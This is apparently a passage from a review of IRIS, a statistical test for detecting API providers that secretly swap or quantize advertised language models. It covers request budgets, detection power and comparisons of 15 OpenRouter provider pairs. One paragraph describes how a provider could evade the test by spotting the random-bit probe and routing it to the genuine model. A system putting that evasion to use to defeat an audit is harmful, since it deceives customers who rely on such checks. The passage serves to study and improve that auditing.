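IRIS sets N, the number of requests, differently when a service is suspected of replacing the model on every request. The tester measures how quickly the error falls as the number of replies of known origin rises from one to four, then extrapolates to estimate the N needed. On Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, one version of this approach reached its accuracy target for 87% of model pairs with about nine requests on average, compared with 73% when every pair was given nine requests.

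The planned budgets were less reliable for partial substitution. Zhang and colleagues calculated budgets for 90% power at ρ = 30% among 17 models on OpenRouter. The budgets averaged 112 requests, but the actual power averaged 73%, and only 18% of the pairs reached the target. The estimates of the rates a and q were rough because each pair had only about 33 replies.

In a larger test with a fixed 80 requests, IRIS detected 30% substitution with a power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Power fell to 0.30 at 10% substitution and 0.11 at 5%. As in the API-TAIL experiments, the researchers had created the mixtures themselves. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs because the test could not separate them well enough. Many of the excluded pairs were closely related models, such as two Qwen3 models of different sizes, and these are the substitutions that would tempt a provider.

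This version of the test compares the rate of tells with a fixed honest rate, so it needs on the order of 1/ρ² requests. In a different analysis of the same commercial models, the number of requests grew at a rate closer to 1/ρ. Separating honest from mixed batches with an AUROC of 0.95 typically took 8 requests at 40% substitution, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. An AUROC does not fix the false-alarm rate in advance. In separate experiments that did fix it, growth was still close to 1/ρ for clearly different models, but calibration took thousands of reference replies.

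A provider could easily recognize a request for 16 random bits and send it to the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the request in an ordinary task, for example by asking for a few random digits before the answer. This makes evasion harder, but a provider could still look for that instruction.

### Fourteen of 15 provider pairs

Zhang and colleagues also compared real providers with one another. For three open-weight models that OpenRouter offers through several companies, they collected 80 replies from every provider to each of two random-string prompts. They used a fixed number of requests instead of having IRIS calculate one. They then trained a classifier to tell each pair of providers apart and found a significant difference in 14 of 15 pairs.

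The test could tell a 4-bit endpoint for DeepSeek's chat model from an 8-bit one using a single reply, with an AUROC of 0.97. The only pair that passed was two 16-bit endpoints for Llama-3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.53. The test used the better of two prompts for each pair, which nearly doubles the chance of a false alarm, but the 14 differences are too large for this to explain them.

The cause of these differences is less clear. Two providers that both advertised 8-bit versions of Mistral Nemo could be told apart with an AUROC of 1.00, which the paper attributes to differences in low-level numerical routines. That seems unlikely, because when Price and colleagues ran identical weights in two serving programs, the log-probability of a token typically differed by about 0.05. Over 16 tokens, differences of that size would allow an AUROC of less than 0.6. A different prompt template, an ignored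 temperature setting or different weights would more easily explain a perfect separation.

Comparing two providers also cannot show which one departs from the developer's model. Mistral Nemo is a partial exception, because the four services tested included the developer's own, and the other three all differed from it. But even the developer's service may apply its own settings, as Qwen's does by penalizing repeated tokens, so it is an imperfect reference.
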